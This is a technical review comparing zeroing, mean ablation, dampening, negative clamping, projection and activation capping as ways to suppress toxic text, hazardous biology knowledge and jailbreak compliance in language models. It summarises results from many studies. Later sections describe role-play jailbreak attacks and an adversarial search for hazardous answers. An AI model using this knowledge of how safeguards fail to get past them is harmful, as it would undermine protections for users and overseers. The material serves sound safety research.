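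Zeroing and mean replacement might have very different effects on one group of heads. Bair and colleagues found "universal" heads, whose removal damages many skills at once, and left them out of the comparison above. Zeroing one such head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 37.9 points. The model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on word problems, and it answered every question in one coding test with the same prime-checking function. Zeroing another universal head, in the first layer, lowered coding scores by 47 points.

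That first-layer head attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text token, so its output should be nearly the same vector on every input. Mean ablation would leave that vector almost intact, whereas zeroing deletes it. Bair and colleagues did not try mean ablation on these heads, so this is a prediction, but it would be easy to test. If it holds, some of the incoherence that zeroing causes would come from deleting a constant that later layers depend on.

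### Damage to unrelated tasks

A safety intervention should leave other abilities intact. Li and Subramani measured whether zero and mean ablation do this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they selected important units with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of changing a unit.

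The table gives the average necessity and the average specificity gap. Necessity, as before, is the extra damage relative to a matched random ablation. The specificity gap is how many more points a task loses from removing its own units than from removing units selected for other tasks.

| Units and selection method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
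|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Using the mean barely made whole heads and blocks more task-specific, because the tasks share them. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG selected the same 17 components for all six tasks, 14 of them MLP blocks.

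Li and Subramani also zeroed only the components that belonged to one task and not to another. For every task except addition, this still damaged the other tasks about as much as the task the components belonged to, or more. Zeroing the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neurons were more selective, but removing them also harmed other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing a task's own neurons removed all the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on three other tasks. Zeroing a different task's neurons removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. Sparse features gave almost the same result with about a tenth as many units, an average of 226 compared with 2,242 neurons. For the two remaining tasks, logic and name completion, there was no gap between zeroing the task's own units and zeroing another task's, whichever kind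 of unit was used, because removing their own units had little effect.

Mean ablation made neurons look more selective than zeroing did, though the size of the effect varied by model. With EAP-IG, the specificity gap rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points in Llama-3.2-3B but only from 43.5 to 44.1 in Qwen3-4B. The likely reason mean ablation looked more selective is that Li and Subramani averaged activations over altered versions of the target task's prompts. These kept the format but changed the answer, so the mean would have preserved information about the format. If so, some of the damage that zeroing neurons does to unrelated tasks is avoidable. They caution that their findings apply less directly to safety methods that edit directions.

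### Removing half of a model or more

If a small change pushes later layers slightly outside their usual range, a large one might push them much further. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ran an early test of this in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They replaced randomly chosen attention neurons, the individual numbers that a head computes before its output returns to the residual stream. They tried replacing each neuron's activation with zero, its mean, its peak (its most common value), or activations resampled from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model.

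The table shows how often three language models predicted the right token after losing 50% or 90% of these neurons.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B, 50% | Mistral 7B, 90% | OPT 1.3B, 90% | RoBERTa, 50% | RoBERTa, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1 | 60.1 | 55.1 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 11.7 | 12.8 | 52.6 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 9.5 | 11.1 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
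| Random characters | 27.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| Random tokens | 26.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| Generated text | 17.9 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 16.1 | 2.3 |

Even with half of the neurons replaced, the three constants stayed within a few points of one another, while resampling did far more damage. OPT showed the same pattern with 50% replaced. Resampling left it with 26% to 30% accuracy and a much higher prediction error than any constant did. In a vision transformer, which classifies images, the three constants cut accuracy from 80% to about 48%, and activations from random pixels cut it to 39%. With 90% replaced, that model had almost no accuracy left under any of the replacements.

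Pochinkov and colleagues found that zero, mean and peak values gave similar results, which they attribute to most attention neurons having values spread symmetrically around zero. They chose attention neurons partly because these lack the activation function that makes MLP neurons favour positive values, so their result may not hold for MLP neurons. Their evidence against resampling is also weaker than it appears, because they sampled activations from random characters and tokens, which are nothing like the test text. The ranking of the methods also varies. In RoBERTa at 90% ablation, zero gave the best accuracy and random tokens gave the lowest prediction error, although by then the model was getting nearly nine in ten tokens wrong.

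Replacing whole attention heads and MLP blocks with their mean activations allowed more of a model to be removed than zeroing them did. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tried to shrink GPT-2-small to the parts it needs to complete three-letter acronyms. They worked back from the last layer and removed each component whose replacement barely changed the model's predictions. Zeroing let them remove about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed, whereas using means let them remove 33% and keep 100% accuracy, with only two of the 144 attention heads left. A version 66% smaller, with three heads and six MLP blocks, still scored 83.6%.

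García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zeros push later components outside their normal range, so more of the model must be kept. They also point out that a mean-ablated component adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. A developer can store that vector and delete the component, so mean ablation need not slow the model down.

The replacement value can also matter when researchers keep a small set of components and replace all the others to test whether the set can do a task alone. It reversed one of Nur'aini and colleagues' results, a comparison between the heads they had selected for sentiment and an equal number of heads with relevance scores close to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, when the others were set to their mean values, keeping only the selected heads preserved 90.9% of the model's accuracy, while keeping only the irrelevant heads preserved 62.1%. When the others were set to zero,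 the selected heads preserved 64.0% and the irrelevant heads 69.9%, so a test using only zeros would suggest that the irrelevant heads better explain how the model classifies sentiment.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the opposite ordering. Its method identifies the parts of a transformer behind a given prediction. When the researchers kept only those parts, 33% of predictions stayed the same with zeros elsewhere, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. When they removed those parts and kept the rest, the three results were within seven points of one another. The researchers considered the 33% misleading because the advantage of zeros did not come from the parts they had kept.

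### Where the studies disagree

These studies disagree on whether zeroing or mean replacement does less damage when little of the model remains. The reference dataset may be part of the reason. García-Carrasco and colleagues took their means from prompts for the task itself, and Nur'aini and colleagues took theirs from 75 Indonesian sentiment examples, balanced so that no label dominated. Such means restore whatever the prompts share, such as the template or the instruction to name a sentiment, leaving less for the surviving heads to compute. Means over more varied text would restore less, which might account for the 5% in *Through the Looking Glass*. This explanation is a guess, because none of these papers changed only the reference dataset.

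It's also unclear whether the choice matters more when replacing the whole outputs of heads and blocks than when replacing single neurons. Comparing Pochinkov's results for attention neurons with García-Carrasco's for heads and blocks suggests that it does, but those experiments also differed in the task, the model and how the researchers chose what to remove. Li and Subramani tested both kinds of component in the same models and found the reverse. At the settings in the table above, the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks, but only at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. However, they removed at most about a tenth of the components, so their result does not cover the heavy removal that caused problems in other experiments.

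A safety intervention usually resembles the experiments that removed a few units and kept the rest. In those experiments, replacing activations with zero or the mean often gave similar results on the target task, though Nur'aini and colleagues' larger model is a clear exception. The random control needs to use the same replacement value as the real intervention, and the mean needs to be computed from a reference dataset that resembles the model's actual use. A mean computed over acronym prompts may work well for acronyms but badly for a chat model's open-ended conversations.

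Most of this evidence concerns grammar, arithmetic, sentiment or multiple-choice questions, and much of it comes from scoring a single token. None of the comparisons between zero and other values measured harmful answers or refusals. Two further experiments by Bair and colleagues come closest, but both used only zeros. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut the number of swear words it produced by 80%, while scores on general benchmarks fell by half a point. The swearing test used only 12 prompts, all asking about swear words.

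The other experiment used WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found no set of heads that had a large effect on WMDP scores. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced WMDP scores to chance, but it also reduced scores to chance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with the same multiple-choice format. The head apparently helped the models answer multiple-choice questions, whether or not the knowledge was dangerous.

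## What happens to toxicity and fluency when neurons linked to toxic text are silenced?

In 2024, Suau and colleagues at Apple compared zeroing neurons linked to toxic language with dampening them. They tested seven open models, measuring how toxic each model's writing was and how much fluency it lost. Zeroing barely reduced toxicity in five of the models and cut it sharply in the other two. In the model they examined most closely, the outcome depended on how many neurons they silenced.

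### Finding neurons that respond to toxic text

The researchers treated each neuron as a crude toxicity detector. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a labelled set of Wikipedia comments, through the model and recorded each neuron's highest value on each sentence. From these values they calculated each neuron's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the neuron peaks higher on a random toxic sentence than on a random non-toxic one. A neuron unrelated to toxicity scores about 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

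Suppose a neuron's activation peaks at 5 and 3 on two toxic sentences, and at 4 and 1 on two harmless ones. The toxic sentence has the higher peak in three of the four possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless sentence, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Suau and colleagues searched only the MLP layers for neurons linked to toxic text. They counted both the hidden units and the entries of each MLP's output vector as neurons. By this count MPT-7B, the model they studied in most detail, has 655,360 neurons.

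### Zeroing, DAMP and AURA

The simplest intervention sets the k highest-ranked neurons to zero. Some of the same researchers tried this in 2022 for other concepts. They reported that holding such neurons at a typical high value made a concept appear in the text, but zeroing them did not remove it. They published no measurements of this failure, which is partly why they returned to it in the 2024 paper.

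DAMP dampens each of the top k neurons by the same factor α. AURA (short for AUROC adaptation) acts on every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 and gives each its own factor:

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) = 2(1 − AUROC)

For the neuron with an AUROC of 0.75, α is 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. If its activation on a new token is 3.2, AURA lowers it to 1.6. With an AUROC of 0.9, AURA would lower the same activation to 0.64, and with an AUROC of 0.52, only to 3.07. AURA has no parameters to tune, whereas zeroing needs a well-chosen k and DAMP needs both k and α.

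### How many neurons can MPT-7B lose?

To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues used 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset designed to draw out toxic language. The model continued each opening 25 times, and an opening counted as toxic if a classifier flagged at least one continuation. They measured fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

Zeroing a small number of MPT-7B's top-ranked neurons reduced toxicity a little. Beyond about 2,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, both perplexity and toxicity began to rise. Halving the activations instead worked for up to about 4,000 neurons and cut toxicity much further. The random control described earlier had little effect on toxicity, so the choice of neurons mattered as well as their number.

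| Intervention on MPT-7B | Neurons changed | Toxicity divided by | Perplexity (5.98 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Best k | 1.1 | +0.06 |
| Zeroing | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | Above 1,000 |
| DAMP | Best k | 2.3 | +0.92 |
| DAMP | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | Above 1,000 |
| AURA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 | +0.34 |

DAMP destroyed the model's fluency when applied to every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, just as zeroing did. This cannot be true of every α, since a factor of 0.99 would change almost nothing. The result presumably refers to an α near 0.5. AURA could act on the same neurons without destroying fluency because most of them detect toxicity only slightly better than chance, so AURA multiplies their activations by factors close to one.

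Suau and colleagues attribute the advantage of halving activations over zeroing them to the contextual signal that halving preserves. The total amount removed may also matter. If the neurons have similar activations, halving 4,000 of them removes as much in total as zeroing 2,000, and MPT-7B began to degrade at roughly those numbers. They did not compare the two methods at equal total change.

It's less clear why excessive zeroing made the model more toxic. The scoring rule may be one reason, because it gives a damaged model 25 chances to produce erratic text that the classifier flags.

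### The results across seven models

For zeroing, the table below uses the value of k that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2. AURA was not tuned this way. Toxicity is the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The accuracy columns show the change in percentage points, averaged over five question-answering and common-sense tests.

| Model | Toxicity: before / zeroing / AURA | Perplexity: zeroing / AURA | Accuracy: zeroing / AURA |
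|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38.2 / 34.8 / 28.9 | −0.17 / −0.96 | −0.1 / 0.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2 / 34.6 / 18.0 | −0.01 / +0.52 | +0.3 / −2.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5 / 38.9 / 24.3 | −0.01 / +0.24 | −0.3 / −0.3 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3 / 29.0 / 18.7 | +0.06 / +0.34 | +0.3 / −1.2 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2 / 34.1 / 24.0 | +0.06 / +0.26 | −0.6 / −1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9 / 13.1 / 21.8 | +1.94 / +1.98 | −4.0 / +0.2 |
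| Mistral-7B | 38.0 / 10.3 / 17.3 | +0.54 / +0.72 | −0.4 / −0.1 |

On Falcon-7B, zeroing barely reduced toxicity even with the best k, while AURA cut it 2.1 times. On Mistral-7B, zeroing did better on both measures, cutting toxicity 3.7 times and raising perplexity by 0.54 points, compared with 2.2 times and 0.72 points for AURA. When the researchers varied α in DAMP on Mistral-7B, the best value was zero. On Llama 2, zeroing also cut toxicity more than AURA did, with almost the same rise in perplexity, but it lowered accuracy by 4 points.

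DAMP beat zeroing on MPT-7B when each used its best settings, but the study doesn't show that dampening is better in general. The collapse in fluency came from making a large change to too many neurons, which happened with DAMP as well as zeroing. The best value and the best number of neurons both differ from model to model. AURA's main advantage is that it works moderately well across models without a search for these settings.

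Suau and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B behaves differently because of SwiGLU, an MLP design in which each hidden value is the product of two numbers. Llama 2 also uses it, but the other five models don't. Toxicity may also be more concentrated in Mistral-7B. Of the three 7-billion-parameter models they compared on this point, it had the fewest neurons with an AUROC above 0.5, but also the neuron that best detected toxicity. If a few neurons carry most of the signal, a developer can zero them without changing much else. Nobody has tested either explanation.

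### What the averages hide

AURA lowers average scores only slightly, but it causes a large loss on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Falcon-7B's score fell from 38.2% to 22.7% with AURA, and MPT-7B's from 27.5% to 18.1%. In the average, these losses were partly offset by gains of about 5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Some of the TriviaQA drop comes from strict scoring, because the dampened model sometimes gave a full sentence where the original gave one word, and this counts as wrong. Accepting any answer that contained the original model's answer reduced Falcon-7B's loss from 15.5 points to about 9.

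Zeroing caused a similar loss in the models where it reduced toxicity most. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 fell from 49.0% to 31.8% with zeroing but only to 46.4% with AURA. Mistral-7B fell from 59.3% to 52.8% with zeroing and to 56.7% with AURA, though the drop from zeroing barely shows in its average accuracy.

Human raters also noticed more damage than perplexity had indicated. They compared continuations from each model with and without AURA, on 100 prompts per model. Averaged over the seven models, they judged the AURA version less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, but less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, they judged the AURA version less coherent in half of cases and more coherent in only 7%. Zeroing was not tested this way, so it's unknown whether human raters would confirm Mistral-7B's good numbers under zeroing.

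AURA also made toxic text much less predictable to the models. Mistral-7B's perplexity on Jigsaw's toxic comments rose from 168 to 299, while its perplexity on Wikipedia rose by less than one point. Llama 2's perplexity on toxic comments rose from 57 to more than 3,800. This is good evidence that the damage is selective, although the comments come from the dataset used to choose the neurons.

Finally, Suau and colleagues tested AURA on a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions, using twelve prompts that explicitly ask for toxic text. AURA halved toxicity on average but was less effective on some prompts. On one that asked the model to write like a combative, unethical and foolish person, toxicity fell only from 76.7% to 69.7%. Suau and colleagues attribute this to the Jigsaw comments not covering ideas such as foolishness.

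### Changing the distribution instead of the volume

Later work from Apple replaced dampening with a small learned adjustment. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) changed each neuron's activation a to ωa + β, choosing the scale ω and shift β so that the neuron's values on toxic sentences would be distributed like its values on non-toxic ones. Dampening is the special case in which β is zero, and zeroing is the case in which both ω and β are zero.

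They tested this method, Linear-AcT, against AURA on two newer models. Their toxicity rates are much lower than Suau and colleagues' because they generated far fewer continuations. AURA cut toxicity 2.0 times on Gemma2-2B and 3.1 times on Llama3-8B, while Linear-AcT cut it 7.5 and 4.3 times. Linear-AcT lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 1.8 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.8 on Llama3-8B. AURA changed them by no more than 0.2 points.

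AURA did worse than Linear-AcT on Llama3-8B in large part because it changed the MLP layers, while Linear-AcT got its best result in the attention layers. When Rodríguez and colleagues restricted Linear-AcT to Llama3-8B's MLP layers, it left 2.23% of continuations toxic, compared with 1.90% for AURA, and MMLU fell to 61.9% rather than staying at 65.5%. Only the MMLU gap exceeded the variation between runs. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT still reduced toxicity more than AURA in the MLP layers, so the ranking again depends on the model. Neither model's results include zeroing.

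In a follow-up, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained the adjustments for all layers together and added a penalty that left most activations unchanged. On Qwen-7B, adjusting about 1% of the activations reduced toxicity as much as adjusting nearly all of them, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. However, the number of activations changed doesn't reliably predict the damage, because some neurons matter far more than others. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), disrupting a few critical neurons can cause several language abilities to break down.

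The same experiments show that a broken model can look safe. One older method, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at every layer, cut DeepSeek-7B's toxicity from 4.30% to 0.07%, but it also raised perplexity from 8.49 to over 1,000 and pushed the MMLU score below chance. Rodríguez and colleagues treat the toxicity figure as invalid. Zeroing too many neurons in MPT-7B had raised its toxicity score, so damage to a model can move the score in either direction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds that steering methods are hard to compare because the results depend on how strongly each one is applied.

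### Are single neurons the right target?

In *Redefining Experts* (NeurIPS 2025), Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue that silencing neurons that respond to toxic text suppresses a model's ability to recognise toxicity as well as its tendency to produce it. On the Jigsaw data, their neuron-based detectors had an average AUROC of only 0.55, compared with 0.63 for detectors that used a whole layer. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because the smallest AURA factors in Suau and colleagues' models were around 0.2 to 0.3, which implies that their best neurons had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90.

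Their alternative, EigenShift, edits the matrix that converts the final hidden state into scores for each token. It splits this matrix into separate directions, finds those most active before toxic tokens, and reduces their weight. They compared it with zeroing, DAMP and AURA on five models, all of which Suau and colleagues had also used, and ranked the methods by a combined score:

score = 2TQ / (T + Q), where Q = 1 / (1 + |P|)

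Here T is the fraction by which toxicity fell and P is the fractional change in perplexity. Shaik and colleagues report that EigenShift scored better than the other methods on every model except MPT-7B, where it was on par with AURA.

There are reasons to doubt this ranking. Their headline result for EigenShift is a 58% cut in toxicity, with a score of 60%. They describe the accompanying 3.62-point rise in perplexity as minimal, but their formula implies that perplexity rose by nearly 60%, and the rise would have broken the 2-point limit that Suau and colleagues set for zeroing. On the same formula, Suau and colleagues' figures for Mistral-7B would give zeroing a score of 81% and AURA 68%. Either EigenShift did far better on Mistral-7B than in the headline result, or the re-implemented zeroing did far worse than the original, perhaps because of a different k.

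An independent test of EigenShift points to the second explanation. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, ran its official code on Mistral-7B. Toxicity fell from 50.4% to 34.6% and perplexity rose from 7.71 to 11.60, for a score of 43%. They scored toxicity differently from Suau and colleagues, so the comparison between the two sets of figures is rough.

*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) applied AURA's formula to models that process images as well as text, dampening MLP neurons in the layers where the two kinds of input have been combined. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 45.0% to 4.5% across test scenarios that included fraud and malware as well as hate speech. This reduction was much larger than the one AURA achieved on toxic text. One reason may be that some of the images used to rank the neurons came from the same benchmark as the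 test images, although Wang and colleagues kept the two sets separate.

### Partial removal of a toxic subspace

Singh and colleagues also applied dampening to a subspace instead of individual neurons. For each toxic token the model had produced, they calculated which change to the final hidden state would most increase that token's probability. They then found the few directions that these changes had most in common. If P is the matrix that projects a vector onto this subspace, the intervention is:

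h′ = h − βPh

Setting β = 1 gives full projection, while β = 0.5 halves the toxic component. In Mistral-7B, toxicity fell steadily as β increased, while perplexity stayed near its original level until β reached about 0.7, then rose sharply but remained below 10. Singh and colleagues chose β = 0.5, which cut toxicity from 50.4% to 31.4% and raised perplexity from 7.71 to 9.19. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks did not fall. The method had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model.

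In Mistral-7B, halving worked better than zeroing for this subspace, while zeroing worked best for individual neurons. The reason for this difference is unclear because the two experiments differ in many ways, including which layers they changed and how they measured toxicity.

Singh and colleagues got a better result by adding a classifier that predicted when the model was about to produce toxic text, and applying a stronger intervention only then. Toxicity fell further, to 28.6%, and perplexity rose only to 8.58. This supports what Suau and colleagues speculated in 2024, that intervening only when the unwanted behaviour appears would preserve more of the model's abilities.

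## How do zeroing, negative clamping and capping compare for a single feature or direction?

Sparse features should suit the selective intervention that worked for Singh and colleagues, because each feature is inactive on most text until its concept appears. But in an early attempt to suppress hazardous knowledge using these features, setting a feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the researchers had to set it to a strongly negative value instead. Removing a whole direction from every layer has worked better than zeroing a feature at one layer. Capping has cut harmful answers by more than half with no measured loss of ability, although the researchers chose its settings using the same tests that measured these results. These comparisons are indirect, because none of these studies ran all three methods on the same feature or direction.

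### Clamping a biology feature to zero and below

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. The first model got 44% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options.

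One sparse feature in the middle of gemma-2b-it responded to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its value reached 10.88 on the WMDP text but only 2.6 on ordinary web text. Whenever the feature was active, the researchers replaced its value z with a constant c. If d is the feature's decoder vector, which the autoencoder multiplies by z when it rebuilds the activation h, the intervention is:

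h′ = h + (c − z)d if z > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

They tried values of c from 0 down to −200 on one question that the model normally answered correctly with more than 99% confidence.

| Clamp value | Answer to the question | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct, still above 99% | None noticeable |
| 0 to −5 | Almost unchanged | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | Probability starts moving to one wrong option | Very small |
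| −18 to −20 | Wrong option, above 99% | Very small |
| Below −20 | No further change | Loss on web text grows by orders of magnitude, but from a tiny base |

On unrelated MMLU subjects, such as geography and US history, accuracy did not fall at any value down to −30.

Clamping a feature at −20 differs from removing it because the autoencoder's features are never negative on natural text, so later layers have never received this value from the feature. If z is 10 and d has length one, clamping at zero moves the activation by 10, while clamping at −20 moves it by 30 and leaves the feature contributing in the opposite direction. The clamped model put nearly all its probability on one wrong option, which looks like spoofing, since a model that had only lost the information should spread its probability over the four options.

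Farrell and colleagues raise the same possibility, that the clamp may replace old information with new instead of destroying it. When they reordered the answer options, the clamped model failed on 19 of the 24 orderings, about the same as the 18 expected from guessing. With other features and questions, failures ranged from 2 to 24.

Zeroing also failed in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), which studied a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from training data warning against it. Holding four sparse features associated with the behaviour at zero left it at 88%. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways that compensate for the missing features. But multiplying the features by two or five had no significant effect either, which suggests that they responded to the context in which the behaviour appeared but did not cause the behaviour.

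Zero can still work as a target for a feature's value if training changes the model's weights to reach it. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robot arms. These models sometimes continue as if the gripper held an object when it is empty. The researchers found the sparse features that were most active during these failures, then trained the model with a penalty on the square of those features' values. A second term rewarded features associated with success.

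The rate of these failures fell by 21.7 percentage points and task success rose by 22.1. However, 11% of the behaviours that had succeeded before training stopped working. It's unclear how much of the gain came from suppressing the bad features, because the training also strengthened the good ones.

### Does the feature's direction matter, or only when it is active?

A clamped feature's value determines when the intervention happens, and its decoder vector determines the direction in which the activation moves. A large shift in any direction might disrupt the model's answer, in which case the feature would be useful only for detecting biology text.

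Farrell and colleagues tested this by clamping randomly chosen features whenever the original features became active. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random vectors suppressed much less biology knowledge and increased loss on web text more than the original ones did, so the direction mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the model in the example above, random vectors worked as well as the original ones. The fall in accuracy there may come more from a large disturbance at the right moment than from what the features represent.

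Clamping a single feature affects only some of the questions, so the researchers also clamped 10, 20 or 50 at once in gemma-2-2b-it. They looked for features that were rarely active on Wikipedia text but often active on hazardous biology text. Clamping ten features gave the best results when the researchers measured damage by loss on web text. Clamping to a fixed negative value also had fewer side effects than multiplying each feature by a negative number, which makes the intervention stronger when the feature is more active.

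Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with representation misdirection, a training method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random target. For a similar fall in WMDP accuracy, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more but increased loss on web text less, so which method looked better depended on the measure. They concluded that clamping could not compete without a large change to either the autoencoders or the intervention.

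### Why a negative clamp needs a threshold

The rule "clamp whenever z > 0" changes the activation almost as much when a feature fires weakly as when it fires strongly. With a clamp at −300 and a decoder vector of length one, clamping a feature at 10 moves the activation by 310, and clamping a feature at 0.01 moves it by 300.01. A harmless sentence that barely triggers the feature therefore gets nearly the full disturbance. Dampening avoids this because it reduces small values by only a small amount.

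Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the threshold so that faint activations no longer triggered the clamp. They justified this by reporting that at most 19% of features were ever exactly zero on their data. That figure is hard to reconcile with the autoencoder Farrell and colleagues used on gemma-2-2b-it, which comes from the same public collection and has only about 59 of its 16,000 features active on an average token. But a threshold makes sense even if exact zeros are common, because it prevents large changes to the activations on weak evidence.

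Two versions of negative clamping were tested on gemma-2-2b, a model without instruction training. "Clamp Prime" sets five biology features to −300 when they exceed the threshold. "Refusal Clamp" sets one other feature to −500 if any of ten biology features exceeds 0.05. An automatic labelling system had described that other feature as related to refusal.

To measure what the model kept, they calculated retention, the share of its above-chance accuracy that survived:

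R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25), with a maximum of 1

Their overall score is retention on harmless questions multiplied by one minus retention on hazardous ones. The table shows the best result for each method.

| Method | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy (selected subjects) | MMLU retention | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
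| Representation misdirection | 31.5% | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Refusal Clamp's overall score is less than 0.02 higher than representation misdirection's, but clamping removed about 12% of the model's above-chance knowledge of harmless subjects, while misdirection removed none. Clamping is preferable here only if a further four-point fall in hazardous accuracy is worth that loss. The comparison may also slightly favour clamping, because Khoriaty and colleagues picked features that distinguish hazardous biology from safe biology, but trained the misdirection model with only Wikipedia text as its harmless examples.

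If the label is right, a large negative value on a refusal feature should make the model less likely to refuse. Refusal Clamp therefore probably works by disrupting the model whenever it detects hazardous biology. In a small adversarial test, the researchers searched for text that would make the model give a hazardous answer. The clamped model produced gibberish, as did the model trained with misdirection. Gibberish contains no hazardous information, but a user whose harmless question triggers the clamp would get it too.

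### Removing one direction from every layer

Zeroing looks much better in a study of models that process both images and text. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in PaliGemma 2 associated with unsafe requests, then projected them out one at a time. They tested this on VLSBench, whose prompts look harmless without the image. A judge model classified each answer by whether it complied with the unsafe request.

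Removing the most effective direction in each of six categories, such as self-harm and privacy, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 18 to 28 percentage points. Accuracy on yes/no questions about ordinary images rose or fell by less than one point. On a separate set of benign prompts, the rate of unsafe answers rose by at most one point.

Projection removes more than zeroing a feature does. Suppose another active feature has a value of 10 and its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.5 with d, where both are unit vectors. Zeroing the target feature still leaves the other feature's component of 5 along d, which projection would remove. Batra and colleagues also projected at three points in every layer (after attention, after the MLP and at the layer's output), so later layers could not write the direction back into the text tokens. Farrell and colleagues intervened in only one layer. The two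 studies also measured different things, and it may be easier to change whether a model goes along with a request than to erase a fact it knows.

The range of 18 to 28 points overstates the effect of a typical direction. Batra and colleagues tested 1,061 candidates, and the average fall was 9.7 points, with almost no change on ordinary image questions. They found the candidates using unsafe prompts from the same benchmark they used to measure the fall. A minority of candidates made the model's text break down instead of making the model refuse, and the researchers had to filter these out afterwards. Yes/no questions would not reveal a milder loss of fluency.

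The choice of direction seems to matter more for side effects than the choice of zero as the value. In an experiment on spatial reasoning with the same model, Batra and colleagues first selected features only because they were more active on spatial questions. Projecting out those features' directions lowered accuracy by 15 points on spatial questions and by 26 on general image questions. They then kept only the features that had changed when the model learned to process images and that stayed active when they replaced the question with a neutral one. The same operation on these features lowered spatial accuracy by 12 points and general accuracy by 0.1.

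### Capping along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* keeps activations from falling too low along a desirable direction instead of removing a harmful one. This direction, v, points from the model's average activation when playing other characters to its average activation when answering as its ordinary self. If h·v is below a threshold τ, the floor described earlier raises it to τ.

To choose τ, the researchers collected responses in which each model answered questions either as itself or in one of 275 roles. They calculated h·v for these responses and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as floors. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability, and it is close to the average for the model's ordinary responses. The paper describes the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th, so the percentiles appear to count down from the Assistant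 end.

Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers measured harm on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. They measured ability on IFEval (instruction following, 541 problems), MMLU Pro (general knowledge, 1,400), GSM8K (mathematics, 1,000) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence, 171).

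Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on the benchmarks, and some scores rose slightly. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%, so capping only partly protects against this attack.

### Why should it cost less to leave ordinary values alone?

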